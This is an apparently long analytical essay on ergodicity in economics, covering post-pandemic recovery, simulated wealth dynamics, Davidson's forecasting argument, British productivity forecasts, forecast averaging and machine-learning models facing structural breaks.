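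Growth figures in IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) make it possible to check the later record. Compounded, they imply that output in advanced economies was about 11 percent higher in 2025 than in 2019, while world output at market exchange rates was about 16 percent higher. Whether this amounts to a full recovery depends on how fast output would have grown without the pandemic:

| Growth assumed from 2019 to 2025 | Advanced economies in 2025 | World in 2025 |
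|---|---|---|
| Average for 2008–17 | 2.6% above path | 0.8% above path |
| Rate in 2019 | 0.9% below path | 0.3% below path |
| Average for 2018 and 2019 | 2.1% below path | 2.1% below path |

The 2008–17 average is probably too low a standard because it includes the global financial crisis. The 2018–19 average may be too high if those were unusually good years. But even against the 2018–19 average, the shortfall in advanced economies is about a quarter of the 8.4 percent that Ball found after 2008. Someone who assumed that lasting damage is proportional to the depth of a recession would have multiplied Ball's figure by three and predicted a loss of about 25 percent.

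The result fits the earlier finding that financial crises do more lasting damage than other recessions. World Bank (2026) contrasts the strong recovery after the pandemic with the years after 2009, when private debts, renewed trouble at banks and the euro-area debt crisis held back growth. The rapid fall in American unemployment after April 2020 also fits the plucking model. However, governments spent heavily to support workers and firms, and nobody can observe how economies would have recovered without that support. Believers in hysteresis can reasonably argue that it prevented lasting damage.

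The averages also combine very different national records. In October 2021, the IMF still expected most countries to have lower output in 2024 than it had projected before the pandemic. The Policy Center for the New South noted that the exceptions were the United States and the emerging economies of eastern Europe. The forecast for the United States proved right. American output grew about 12 percent from 2019 to 2024, or about 2.4 percent a year, faster than most forecasters had expected before the pandemic. German output hardly changed over the same period.

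The German shortfall is an unreliable measure of damage from the pandemic, because Germany also lost its supply of cheap Russian gas in 2022 and its export industries faced growing competition from China. Output would probably have fallen below its earlier path even if the 2020 recession had had no lasting effect. Every comparison over several years has the same problem, because an economy rarely goes that long without another shock. Comparing many countries helps only if the later shocks differ between them, but the inflation and higher interest rates of 2022 and 2023 reached most of them at once.

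Poorer countries had less money to spend on support, and the IMF expected them to suffer larger lasting losses than rich ones. The World Bank has since described the global recovery as stronger than expected but uneven. It expects 1.2 billion young people in emerging and developing economies to enter the labour force over the next decade. If the studies of graduates in rich countries apply to them, those who start work where the recovery has been weak could earn less for years, even if world output has returned to its pre-recession trend.

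## Simulated economies and the distribution of wealth

A modeller can rerun a simulated economy as often as computing power allows, but nobody can rerun the 2020 recession to see what would have happened without the government support that followed it. Rerunning is especially useful for agent-based models, in which many simulated households, firms or traders each follow their own rules. These models are usually too complicated to solve on paper, so modellers have to test their output to find out whether they are ergodic.

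### One long run against many short ones

A simulation draws its chance events from a random-number generator, and changing the generator's starting value, or seed, produces a new history under the same rules. If the model is ergodic and its runs last long enough for the effect of their starting conditions to fade, the average over one long run should match the average across many shorter ones.

*Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (Vandin, Giachini and colleagues, 2021) cites a test of this kind that Grazzini published in 2012. The modeller might cut one long run into 100 windows of 1,000 steps and take the mean of each, then take the means of 100 separate runs of 1,000 steps. The modeller then sorts all 200 means by size and counts the unbroken strings of means from the same source. If both sets have the same distribution, they should be well mixed,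 and the count should be about 101, with a standard deviation of 7.

The earlier process whose level is fixed once at 0 or 10 fails this test. If the long run is at 10, all its windows have means near 10, but about half of the short runs have means near 0. The count then falls to about 68, more than four standard deviations too low.

A test that changes only the seed can miss a stable state, so the starting point has to vary as well. In the earlier unemployment model with stable states at 5 and 20 percent, runs that all start at 5 percent with only mild shocks will stay near 5 percent whatever the seed, and the modeller will never see the stable state at 20 percent.

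An ergodic model can also fail the test if the short runs are still approaching their long-run level. For example, if a series starts at 0 and on average closes 1 percent of its gap from 100 at each step, the mean of its first 1,000 steps is about 90, while the mean of later windows in a long run is 100. Modellers therefore discard the early steps, known as the warm-up.

### Two simulated betting markets

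Vandin and colleagues automated these choices. Their program lengthens a run until the window means look like independent draws from a normal distribution, and treats the steps up to that point as warm-up. It then adds steps or runs until the estimate is as precise as the user requested. If the estimates from the long run and the separate runs differ by more than that precision allows, the model is probably non-ergodic.

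Vandin and colleagues tried the program on a market in which two traders bet repeatedly on an event with a 45 percent chance of happening. One trader believes the chance is 20 percent and the other believes it is 50 percent. Given their attitudes to risk, one of them eventually wins all the money, and the price settles at the winner's belief. The sequence of events determines who wins. They added noise to the recorded price to make the two end states harder to detect.

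One long run gave an average price of 0.498, while 2,604 separate runs gave an average of 0.426. The second figure implies that about a quarter of the runs ended at 0.20 and the rest at 0.50. A modeller with only the long run would have missed that the trader with the less accurate belief can end up with all the wealth. But 0.426 is also a poor forecast, because the price does not settle there in any run. In another version of the market, where both traders survive, the two methods gave 0.403 and 0.404, and the program correctly reported no problem.

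In another market, discarding too few early steps gave wrong estimates of the traders' long-run wealth. The three traders believe that the chance of an event is 30, 50 and 80 percent, but they bet cautiously, so money changes hands slowly. Kets and colleagues (2014) discarded the first 90,000 steps of each run and averaged the next 10,000 over 1,000 runs. When the true chance is 60 percent, this method gives the traders 9, 52 and 39 percent of the wealth. A later mathematical proof showed that at most two of them can keep any wealth in the long run. The automated program found that the warm-up lasted more than 4 million steps, and estimated the final shares at 0, 67 and 33 percent.

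More runs would not have corrected the original estimate, because every run stopped too early. The market price would have been little help in detecting the error, because it equals the wealth-weighted average belief, which is about 0.60 with either set of wealth shares. One quantity in a model can therefore look settled long before another does.

### Compound growth with redistribution

Slow convergence also matters for forecasts of inequality. When wealth follows compound growth alone, it becomes ever more concentrated. Berman, Peters and Adamou (2016), in *Far from equilibrium*, added redistribution to that model:

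$$dx_i=x_i(\mu\,dt+\sigma\,dW_i)-\tau\,(x_i-\langle x\rangle)\,dt$$

Here $x_i$ is one person's wealth, $\langle x\rangle$ is the population average and $\tau$ is the redistribution rate. Each year, everyone pays a fraction $\tau$ of their wealth into a pool and receives an equal part of the pool, so people with above-average wealth pay in more than they get back. If $\tau$ is negative, everyone pays in the same amount and receives money in proportion to their wealth, much as tenants pay rent to property owners.

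In a large population, average wealth grows at the rate $\mu$. Relative wealth, $y=x/\langle x\rangle$, then follows

$$dy=-\tau(y-1)\,dt+\sigma y\,dW$$

With $\tau$ at 2 percent a year, a person's expected distance from the average wealth halves in 35 years, so someone with three times the average can expect to have twice the average by then. At −2 percent, the distance doubles in 35 years, so the same person can expect to have five times the average, and someone who starts with half the average can expect to have nothing.

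A stable distribution requires the pull towards the average to balance the spreading effect of luck. Stojkoski and Karbevski (2021), in *Ergodicity breaking in wealth dynamics*, give its formula, which can be written as

$$p(y)\propto y^{-(2+k)}\,e^{-k/y},\qquad k=\frac{2\tau}{\sigma^2}$$

When $\tau$ is positive, the exponential makes very small fortunes rare, and the power of $y$ makes very large ones rare. More redistribution or less volatility reduces inequality. When $\tau$ is negative, the exponential grows without limit as $y$ approaches zero, so the formula has no finite total and does not describe a probability distribution.

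Allowing debt does not help. A person with zero wealth has nothing for luck to multiply but must still pay into the pool, so their wealth turns negative and, in this model, never becomes positive again. Since relative wealth must average 1, the people who remain above zero hold more and more to offset the others' debts.

### The American estimates

Berman and colleagues fitted the model to the United States from 1917 to 2012. They simulated a million people whose initial wealth matched the 1917 distribution, then for each year chose the value of $\tau$ that best reproduced the share of wealth held by the richest. Average wealth grew by 2.1 percent a year. They took volatility from the Dow Jones share index, where it averaged 16 percent.

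After smoothing over ten years, they found that $\tau$ was negative during the stock-market boom of the 1920s, became positive with the New Deal and never exceeded 2 percent a year. It had been negative since the mid-1980s. This surprised them, because they had expected taxes and welfare spending to make it positive.

Convergence was slow even when $\tau$ was positive. In the model, the variance of relative wealth approaches its long-run value at a rate of $2\tau-\sigma^2$. With $\tau$ at its peak of 2 percent and volatility at 14 percent, the rate is about 2 percent a year, so 63 percent of the gap closes in about 50 years. Berman and colleagues found no faster convergence in the American data. In the published version, *Wealth Inequality and the Ergodic Hypothesis* (2021), they concluded that their data do not support the common assumption that relative wealth quickly reaches a stable distribution.

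The negative values of $\tau$ are harder to interpret, because the model gives everyone the same expected return and uses $\tau$ to account for everything else. If rich people save more of their income or earn higher returns, their share rises and the estimate of $\tau$ falls, even if no money moves from poor to rich. *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution* (Blanchet, 2023) instead separates the effects of savings, labour income, returns, inheritance and other factors in American data since 1962.

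In *Wealth*, an essay on the project, Peters concedes that "the model may be fooling us". When the researchers included people's earnings, $\tau$ became more negative for the years before about 2000 and hardly changed for later years. Leaving out earnings therefore does not explain the negative values, though differences in saving or returns still might.

The wealth data are themselves estimates. *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913* (Saez and Zucman, 2014) infers wealth mainly from the income it produces. If a taxpayer reports 5,000 dollars of interest and the assumed return is 5 percent, the method assigns 100,000 dollars of wealth. If the true return is 10 percent, the taxpayer has only 50,000. Saez and Zucman successfully tested the method on three datasets that record both income and wealth. Still, any error that grew over time would look like a change in $\tau$.

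Volatility is also uncertain, because a fall in a share index affects all shareholders at once, whereas in the model each person has separate luck. Berman and colleagues found that volatilities between 10 and 20 percent gave similar results. People whose wealth is mostly in one business may face more risk than that, in which case luck would explain more of the rise in inequality and $\tau$ would be less negative.

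A negative rate also cannot be permanent. Stojkoski and Karbevski show that it would eventually make the average wealth of a finite population swing between positive and negative values. The model covers only one generation, so it omits deaths and inheritance. *Wealth Taxation as a Drift Modification* (Frøseth, 2026) lists death, income and consumption among the factors that must accompany compound growth to produce a stable distribution. The evidence for slow convergence is therefore stronger than the evidence for negative redistribution, although both depend on a very simple model.

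### Self-fulfilling beliefs and quasi-non-ergodicity

A process is quasi-non-ergodic if it is ergodic in principle but the influence of its past fades too slowly for this to matter within any useful horizon. In *Self-fulfilling prophecies, quasi-non-ergodicity and wealth inequality*, Bouchaud and Farmer argue that the world is quasi-non-ergodic and that this helps to explain why wealth is so unequal.

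In their model, people bet each week on a public event whose probability equals the population's average belief about it. After each week, everyone moves their belief slightly towards what happened. A few people die and are replaced by newcomers with random beliefs. In a large population, the probability $P_t$ therefore follows

$$P_{t+1}=\tfrac12\delta+(1-\delta)\bigl(P_t+\lambda(s_t-P_t)\bigr)$$

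where $s_t$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, $\delta$ is the weekly death rate and $\lambda$ is the weight people give to the latest event. Since $s_t$ has a mean of $P_t$, learning does not pull the probability in either direction on average. Only the newcomers pull it back towards one half. With an expected lifetime of 50 years, the expected gap from one half takes about 35 years to halve.

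Each event moves everyone's beliefs in the same direction. At Bouchaud and Farmer's settings, the probability is about equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 in the long run, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Averaging the probability over 50 years reduces the standard deviation only to about 25 points, and reducing it to 5 points would take more than 3,000 years of data.

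In a blog post of the same name, Farmer (2020) concludes that averaging over the past cannot accurately predict the future. In this model, that is true of the historical mean, but the latest probability is a good forecast for the next year because it typically changes by about 7 points or less in that time. The model also assumes that beliefs determine the odds, so it shows how quasi-non-ergodicity could arise but is not evidence that real economies have it.

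Beliefs affect wealth because people bet according to them. If the market puts the chance of an event at 50 percent, someone who believes it is 60 percent gains 20 percent when it happens and loses 20 percent when it doesn't. Bouchaud and Farmer reported that this produces a realistic Gini coefficient of 0.7. (The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has it all.)

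### Averaging wealth over time hides inequality

Toda (2026), in a September comment also titled *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality*, showed that this figure measures inequality in wealth averaged over time, not inequality at any one date. The simulation has a million "dynasties", and when the person in one dies, a newcomer takes their place. Bouchaud and Farmer's program averaged each dynasty's wealth over 250 dates, spread across 300 years, before calculating the Gini coefficient. Toda reproduced their result, getting 0.697. On the final date of the same simulation, the Gini coefficient was 0.883, and median wealth was about 0.5 percent of the average instead of the reported 39 percent.

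Averaging over time hides inequality because rich and poor periods cancel out, as they do in the version of Samuelson's money model where men and women swap holdings every round. If wealth is ergodic, every dynasty's average eventually approaches the same value, so a longer simulation makes the dynasties look more equal. Toda found this pattern in simulations with 10,000 dynasties:

| Length of simulation | Gini coefficient of dynasty averages | Gini coefficient on the final date |
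|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.758 | 0.812 |
| 300 years | 0.691 | 0.902 |
| 1,000 years | 0.570 | 0.823 |

The correction strengthens Bouchaud and Farmer's claim that differences in belief can produce great inequality, but weakens the match with real data. The national Gini coefficients they used for comparison range from 0.55 to 0.87. After also correcting two smaller programming errors, Toda found an average of 0.879 across 16 simulated histories, just above that range.

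### Using simulations to forecast

Those 16 histories ranged from 0.837 to 0.946. Simulating more people would not remove this variation, because everyone in a history experiences the same public events. Modellers should therefore report how results vary between histories, even when each one includes a million people.

Modellers should also justify the number of runs. Vandin and colleagues re-examined a large model of a whole economy whose creators had averaged 100 runs. They needed up to 378 to estimate average unemployment and bankruptcies at every date with the precision they wanted. Modellers should also show the full distribution, because even a precise mean may not reveal separate end states, as happened in the market with two traders. If each run has a 1 percent chance of ending in a crisis, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 runs will include no crisis.

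To study a model's long-run behaviour, the modeller should discard the warm-up and check that different starting points lead to the same result. A forecast should instead start from the present state of the economy and keep the early steps, because they are the forecast. In Bouchaud and Farmer's model, if the probability is 80 percent today, its expected value in ten years is about 75 percent. Discarding the warm-up and reporting the long-run average would give a forecast of 50 percent.

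Modellers should therefore report how long convergence takes alongside the long-run result. At the fastest rate Berman and colleagues found, only about 18 percent of the gap in the variance of relative wealth closes in ten years. A ten-year forecast of inequality should therefore depend mainly on today's distribution, even if the model has a stable long-run distribution.

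## Whether past data supply the odds of the future

Bouchaud and Farmer could forecast from today's probability because they had written the rules of their model, but forecasters of a real economy have to infer the rules from past data. The economist Paul Davidson argued for more than thirty years that past data cannot supply the odds for many of the decisions that matter most. The econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon have since reached a related conclusion through a different argument that is easier to test.

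### Davidson's argument

According to the theory of rational expectations, people forecast as well as the available information allows, and their mistakes average out to zero because they use the true probabilities. In *Rational Expectations* (1991, first published as an article in 1982), Davidson objects that the theory requires people to find those probabilities in past statistics.

Forecasters can't sample the economy of 2035 the way a pollster samples voters, so they treat data from past decades as if they were such a sample. Davidson called the assumption that this works the "ergodic axiom". In *What Makes Economists So Sure of Themselves, Anyway?*, Davidson (2012) compared it with Newton's account of the heavens. On this view, the economy's future is as fixed as the date of the next eclipse, and people's mistakes resemble the difference between a sample's average and the population's.

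In *A Response to John Kay's Essay on the State of Economics* (Institute for New Economic Thinking), Davidson argued that an economy differs from the solar system because people's decisions create its future. A new tax or a wave of investment can change next year's output but not the date of an eclipse. The profit from a factory that will run for twenty years depends on what rivals build, what people invent and what governments tax, much of which is still undecided. In Davidson's view, a firm deciding whether to build one cannot discover the odds of each outcome because they do not exist yet.

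People who know they cannot calculate the odds sign contracts in money, which fix some of their future income and costs. They may also put off a commitment and hold money instead. Davidson thought the financial crisis of 2007–09 spread in this way, as investors rushed to get out of other assets when supposedly safe mortgage securities became hard to sell.

Davidson objected to assuming a fixed distribution at all, so his argument did not depend on rare disasters. In his account, a crash from the far tail of a fixed distribution (a "black swan", in Nassim Taleb's phrase) still belonged to an ergodic world.

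This view of the economy is plausible, but "non-ergodic" is the wrong name for it. As the four small processes at the start showed, an ergodic process can be unpredictable and a non-ergodic one can be easy to forecast. Astronomers predict eclipses from the law of gravity and the present positions of the sun, earth and moon, without treating past eclipses as a random sample. Statistics can still work where people create the future, as Bouchaud and Farmer's model of self-fulfilling beliefs shows.

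### Could anyone know that an economy is non-ergodic?

O'Donnell (2014) also argued, in *A critique of the ergodic/nonergodic approach to uncertainty*, that ergodicity cannot explain why people feel uncertain, because they can never establish whether their economy is ergodic. Ergodicity concerns averages over infinite time, and people see only a short stretch of one history. O'Donnell also accused Davidson of using two conflicting definitions of ergodicity. A later instalment, *Third contribution to the ergodic/nonergodic critique* (2016), describes a simple ergodic model that lacks many of the properties Davidson attributed to such models.

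O'Donnell preferred to explain uncertainty by the limits of human knowledge and ability. In his view, the firm with the factory is uncertain because it cannot work out the odds, whether or not they exist, so uncertainty does not require non-ergodicity. Both he and Davidson claimed the support of John Maynard Keynes. O'Donnell read Keynes as rejecting the assumption of perfect knowledge, while Davidson read him as rejecting ergodicity.

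Davidson (2015), in *A rejoinder to O'Donnell's critique of the ergodic/nonergodic explanation of Keynes's concept*, answered that O'Donnell's position helps opponents of government intervention, because if nobody can understand how the economy works, officials might only make it worse. Olesen (2016), in *Was Paul Davidson right in using the ENE-approach?*, quotes another part of the reply, in which Davidson asked whether astronomers' successful eclipse predictions were "just lucky calls". O'Donnell responded that his critique applied only to economics.

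The point about intervention does not answer O'Donnell, because a claim can be true and still have unwelcome consequences. A government can also have good reason to insure bank deposits without knowing the long-run distribution of bank failures. Davidson's reply is more useful where he concedes that some economic activity may be ergodic and limits his argument to decisions such as long-term investment. That replaces a claim about the whole economy with a question about particular quantities, which data can at least partly answer.

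Rosser (2015), in *Reconsidering ergodicity and fundamental uncertainty*, found valid points on both sides. Keynes never used the word "ergodicity", but he complained that economic data were not homogeneous over time, meaning that figures from different periods came from different conditions. Rosser noted that studying changes instead of levels, such as growth instead of output, can sometimes fix this. He also gave an endlessly repeating cycle as an example of a stationary but non-ergodic series. But such a cycle, like the money holdings that swap every round in Samuelson's model, is non-ergodic only in Samuelson's stronger sense, so the participants were still using the word in two ways.

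In *Samuelson and Davidson on ergodicity*, Carrión Álvarez and Ehnts suggest dropping the term "ergodicity", which they call a shibboleth, a word that marks its users as members of a party. They would instead separate randomness with stable probabilities from randomness without them, and they think forecasting is possible only when the probabilities are stable. Olesen would ask whether the economy repeats itself, and defends Davidson's message on those terms. Either wording expresses Davidson's point better than "non-ergodic" does, but a forecaster would still need a way to recognise that the probabilities have changed and to decide what to do next.

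### When the mean shifts

In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, Hendry and Mizon distinguish ordinary noise, such as the roll of a die, from rare extreme draws and from changes in the distribution itself. Of these changes, a location shift, which is a sudden change in the mean, usually harms forecasts most.

An extreme draw and a location shift can look alike in the first year. After an extreme draw, the next outcome is probably ordinary, while after a shift, outcomes gather around the new mean. For any distribution with a finite variance, the chance of a draw at least ten standard deviations from the mean is at most 1 in 100. If draws are independent, the chance of two such draws in a row is at most 1 in 10,000. A run of apparently extreme outcomes is therefore good evidence that the mean has moved.

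The usual forecast in economic theory is the conditional mean, the average over possible outcomes given what the forecaster knows. Textbooks prove that it is unbiased. Hendry and Mizon show that the proof needs the distribution to stay the same between the forecast and the outcome. Let growth $g$ vary around a mean $\mu_t$ this year and $\mu_{t+1}$ next year. A forecaster who uses this year's distribution, $D_t$, predicts

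$$\mathbb{E}_{D_t}[g_{t+1}]=\mu_t,\qquad\text{while in fact}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{D_{t+1}}[g_{t+1}]=\mu_{t+1}$$

The forecast is then wrong on average by $\mu_t-\mu_{t+1}$. Not knowing about a shift biases forecasts in one direction, whereas ordinary gaps in a forecaster's information only make them less precise.

Many macroeconomic models also rely on the law of iterated expectations, which implies that people cannot expect to revise their own forecasts up or down. Hendry and Mizon show that this law can fail when distributions shift. In *Change and Rationality in Macroeconomics and Finance Theory*, Frydman and Goldberg (2015) similarly criticize standard rational-expectations models for excluding any structural change that people could not fully anticipate with a quantitative rule.

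Expected values can still give unbiased forecasts when the mean may shift, provided the forecaster knows the odds. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that mean growth will fall from 2.5 to 1 percent. A forecaster who knows this predicts 2.47 percent, which is unbiased across all possible histories, although it is far too high in the year of the fall. A mean computed from a distribution that leaves out the shift is biased. Hendry and Mizon's case therefore depends on the factual claim that forecasters seldom know the odds of the next shift, which is hard to dispute for events like the crisis of 2008. Even a shift that economists can explain afterwards may have been unforeseeable. Changes in oil prices, for example, help to explain inflation but are at least as hard to forecast.

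### The old mean or the latest figure?

Suppose mean growth falls from 2.5 to 1 percent without warning, and that growth varies independently from year to year around its mean, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A model that still uses the old mean will keep predicting 2.5 percent, which is 1.5 points too high on average. Its five-year forecast of the level of output, if made just before the fall, will be more than 7 percent too high on average.

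Another forecaster simply predicts that next year's growth will equal this year's. This forecast is also 1.5 points too high on average in the year of the fall. From then on it has no bias, because the latest figure already reflects the new mean. But it also carries over the latest year's noise. If $\delta$ is the size of the shift and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, the expected squared errors in later years are

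$$\text{old mean: }\ \sigma^2+\delta^2\qquad\qquad\text{latest figure: }\ 2\sigma^2$$

The latest figure is the more accurate forecast only if the shift is larger than the typical noise. If the noise were 2 points instead of 1, the typical error would be 2.8 points with the latest figure and 2.5 with the old mean, even though the old mean would still be too high on average every year.

The table gives typical errors (root mean squared errors, in percentage points) when the noise is 1 point. It also includes a forecaster who averages the last five years.

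| Forecast | Before the fall | Year of the fall | Six or more years later | Ten years from the fall onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old mean of 2.5 percent | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Average of the last five years | 1.10 | 1.86 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Latest figure | 1.41 | 2.06 | 1.41 | 1.49 |

None of the three predicts the fall. The five-year average does best over the next decade, so a historical mean can still be a good forecast after a shift if it drops old data quickly enough. An average over the entire record adjusts much more slowly. After 50 years at 2.5 percent and 10 years at 1 percent, it is about 2.25 percent, still 1.25 points too high.

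Hendry and Mizon tried a latest-figure method on Japanese exports, which collapsed in the financial crisis. (The annual change reached about −0.7 in logarithms, a fall of roughly half.) They fitted a conventional model to monthly data up to June 2008 and used it to forecast each of the next 36 months. Its forecasts were too high while exports were falling and too low while they recovered. A "robust" version, which started from the latest figure and added nearly all of the latest month's change, had a typical error of 0.098, compared with 0.124 for the conventional model. But it overshot when exports changed direction, and its equation had a standard error almost twice that of the conventional model, which gives an idea of how much accuracy it loses in calm periods. Because the test covers a single episode, chosen for its collapse, it cannot show how often the robust version's gains would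 outweigh that loss.

### Britain's productivity forecasts

Britain's official budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), provides a longer test. Output per hour worked grew by 2.2 percent a year in the decade before the financial crisis and, on the figures available until recently, by 0.5 percent a year in the decade after it. *Trend setters* (Thwaites and Christensen, 2025) describes how the OBR kept expecting growth to move back towards its old rate, while repeatedly lowering the rate it expected.

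The OBR's early forecasts showed productivity growth returning to 2.2 percent and then 2 percent, as Prospect's *Productivity growth is the OBR being too optimistic* recounts. In November 2017 the OBR cut its final-year forecast by 0.6 percentage points, to 1.2 percent. Its 2018 long-term projections still assumed that growth would climb to 2 percent from 2030–31 onwards, according to its *Box sets » Labour market » Productivity*.

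The OBR cut its forecast by another 0.1 points in March 2020. By March 2025 it was assuming a medium-term rate of about 1.25 percent, which it justified as roughly halfway between the rates in the decades before and after the crisis. It cut the forecast again in November 2025. Moore reports in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* that the new path rises from 0.7 percent in 2026 to 1.0 percent in 2030. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, puts trend growth at 0.7 percent in 2027 and 1.1 percent in 2031.

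The OBR acknowledges that its successive forecasts of trend productivity were too optimistic. A forecaster with rational expectations should be unable to predict the direction of the next revision, but the main revisions of 2016, 2017, 2020 and 2025 were all downward. If upward and downward revisions had been equally likely each time, the chance of four cuts would have been 1 in 16. That is weak evidence by itself, but the pattern is consistent with a forecaster giving the old mean too much weight after a location shift. Forecasting a recovery only halfway to the old mean reduces the bias but does not remove it. If the true rate had become 0.5 percent, a forecast halfway back to 2.2 percent would still be about 0.85 points too high every year.

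Errors in productivity forecasts are expensive. Thwaites and Christensen calculated that lowering productivity growth by 0.2 points a year would leave a gap of £14 billion in the public finances by 2029–30. But in its 2026 evaluation of its forecasts for 2024–25, the OBR attributed much of the error to unexpected shocks, above all the 2022 rise in energy prices.

Forecasters elsewhere made similar mistakes. The OBR compared successive British and American forecasts made after 2010 and found that productivity had disappointed in many other advanced economies too. But official forecasters are not always too optimistic. The IMF's 2021 forecast of lasting damage from the pandemic now looks too pessimistic for the world as a whole. A forecaster who responded to the errors of the 2010s by lowering every recovery forecast would have done worse after 2020.

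### When the past itself changes

In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) revised the record against which people had judged the OBR. Its new method assumes that employees take more of their annual leave, so they work fewer hours than the old survey figures implied. The OBR shows how this changes average annual growth between 2010 and 2024:

| Measure | Old method | New method |
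|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Output per worker | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Output per hour | 0.4% | 1.0% |

In the revised data, hourly productivity rose by about 15 percent over the fourteen years instead of 6 percent. The slowdown after the crisis is smaller but still there, and the OBR's past productivity forecasts look less over-optimistic in some years. The forecasts of output and tax revenue that went with them look little better, because the revision lowered the estimate of hours worked but left total output almost unchanged. The OBR itself points out that the budget depends on output per worker.

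The revision also shows that a historical mean can be a fragile guide, because revised data can change it even when nothing has happened in the economy. If the weak decade had averaged 1.0 percent instead of 0.5, and the earlier decade still averaged 2.2, the halfway rule would have given 1.6 percent instead of 1.35.

On 17 November 2026 the ONS reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.5 percent higher than a year earlier, and output per worker 2.0 percent higher. A year before, the OBR had cut its forecast of trend growth for 2026 to 0.7 percent. In 2025 analysts at Pantheon Macroeconomics called it "unreasonably pessimistic" to assume near-stagnation forever, according to City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway*. Thwaites and Christensen thought excessive optimism was the more likely mistake, because the good years before 2008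 deserve less weight the further away they are.

The latest year supports Pantheon, but one year is weak evidence of a trend. If growth varies around 1 percent with a standard deviation of 1 point, about one year in fifteen will reach 2.5 percent by chance. The Productivity Institute's *The boom in the denominator*, written before the new method took over, adds another reason for caution by showing that measured productivity had improved because labour input stopped growing, while output was growing more slowly than in the late 2010s. Someone who switched to the latest figure now would be making the opposite bet from the OBR's and would need several more years of data to know whether it was right.

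### What averages still do well

Location shifts do not remove the advantage of averaging several forecasts. For any set of forecasts of the same number,

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-y)^2-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

where $f_i$ are the forecasts, $\bar f$ is their average and $y$ is the outcome. The squared error of the average equals the typical squared error of its members minus their disagreement. If two forecasters predict growth of 2 and 3 percent and the outcome is 1 percent, their squared errors are 1 and 4, with a mean of 2.5, while the average forecast has a squared error of 2.25. The equation is pure arithmetic and needs no assumption about stationarity or ergodicity.

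Averaging forecasts helps most when they fail in different ways. In the earlier example, a forecaster could use the midpoint between the old mean and the latest figure. This halves the bias of the old mean and the noise of the latest figure, so the typical error in the years after the fall is 1.35 points, compared with 1.80 for the old mean and 1.41 for the latest figure. Economists have studied such combinations since the 1960s. *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* proposes something similar within a single econometric model, keeping its causal information but making it adapt to shifts as quickly as a naive method does.

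If every forecaster makes the same mistake, averaging their forecasts does not remove it, and their agreement can give false confidence. HM Treasury's *Forecasts for the UK Economy July 2026* (2026) lists independent forecasts of British growth in 2027 ranging from 0.6 to 1.3 percent. Based on its own past errors, the OBR estimates a one-in-five chance of growth above 2.25 percent and a similar chance of a contraction. If those errors follow a normal distribution, growth has only about a one-in-five chance of landing within the forecasters' range. The OBR warns that its calculation assumes past errors are representative and does not account for current uncertainty. It is still a much better guide to the risks than the narrow range of forecasts.

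Past errors are one kind of base rate, meaning the frequency of an outcome in comparable cases. Base rates can also correct a misleading national average. By 2010 a British forecaster could have consulted Cerra and Saxena's estimates of the lasting losses after banking crises around the world. Such losses did not appear in Britain's own growth before 2008. The average across other countries was more useful here than Britain's own, provided the forecaster chose countries that had suffered the same kind of shock.

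Long-range forecasts can also allow for a mean that drifts. Suppose a forecaster has 70 years of growth data, with yearly noise of 1 point, and wants a range with a 90 percent chance of containing average growth over the next decade. If mean growth is constant, the range is about 0.6 points either side of the central forecast. If the mean also drifts by a typical 0.2 points a year, the range widens to about 1.1 points either side. Seventy years of data are often too few to tell which assumption is right, which is also why unit-root tests are so often inconclusive. The econometricians Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson have therefore designed long-run intervals that allow for different degrees of persistence. These intervals do not assume that the mean stays fixed, but they still rely on past data, so they cannot account for a kind of change that the data do not contain.

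### Machine learning and structural breaks

Landgrebe and Smith, long-standing critics of artificial intelligence, generalized Davidson's argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026). They argue that a system that learns from past data cannot be reliable in a non-ergodic environment. Their wider aim is to show that machines can never match human intelligence, but the argument applies directly to economic forecasting.

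A machine-learning model $f$ learns by reducing its average error on $n$ past examples, each pairing some inputs $x_i$ with an outcome $y_i$:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(f(x_i),y_i\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the size of each error. A low average error on past examples implies a low average error on future ones only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that in non-ergodic systems they do not, so good results in training do not guarantee good results afterwards.

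Landgrebe and Smith are right about the missing guarantee. Hendry and Mizon found the same gap in the proof that conditional means are unbiased. But Landgrebe and Smith, like Davidson, use "non-ergodic" to mean that the distribution changes, and a process can be non-ergodic without such a change. Forecasts can also succeed without the guarantee, as the robust forecasts of Japanese exports show.

How well a model handles a shift in the mean depends on its training data. If the data cover only years in which growth varied around a constant 2.5 percent, the model will learn to ignore the latest figure, because in those years the latest figure did not help predict the next one. It will then keep forecasting 2.5 percent after the mean has fallen to 1 percent, as the model tied to the old mean does.

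Now suppose the model trains on data from many countries, where mean growth moves up or down by 1.5 points about once in twenty years and the yearly noise is again 1 point. The best rule with fixed weights moves the forecast about 28 percent of the way towards each new figure. After a shift, the average error falls from 1.5 points to about 0.3 within five years. Mean growth in these countries is non-ergodic because it wanders without limit. The model can still learn a good rule for following it, because the size and frequency of the shifts stay the same. It would forecast poorly if shifts became much larger or more frequent than any in its training data.

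The argument would also count against human forecasters, who learn from the past too. Economists at the OBR needed years to accept that productivity growth had fallen, although Landgrebe and Smith hold that people can respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation. A human forecaster might notice a war or a new technology before it appears in the growth figures, which is a real advantage over a model given only those figures. A model also given news reports would have much of the same evidence.

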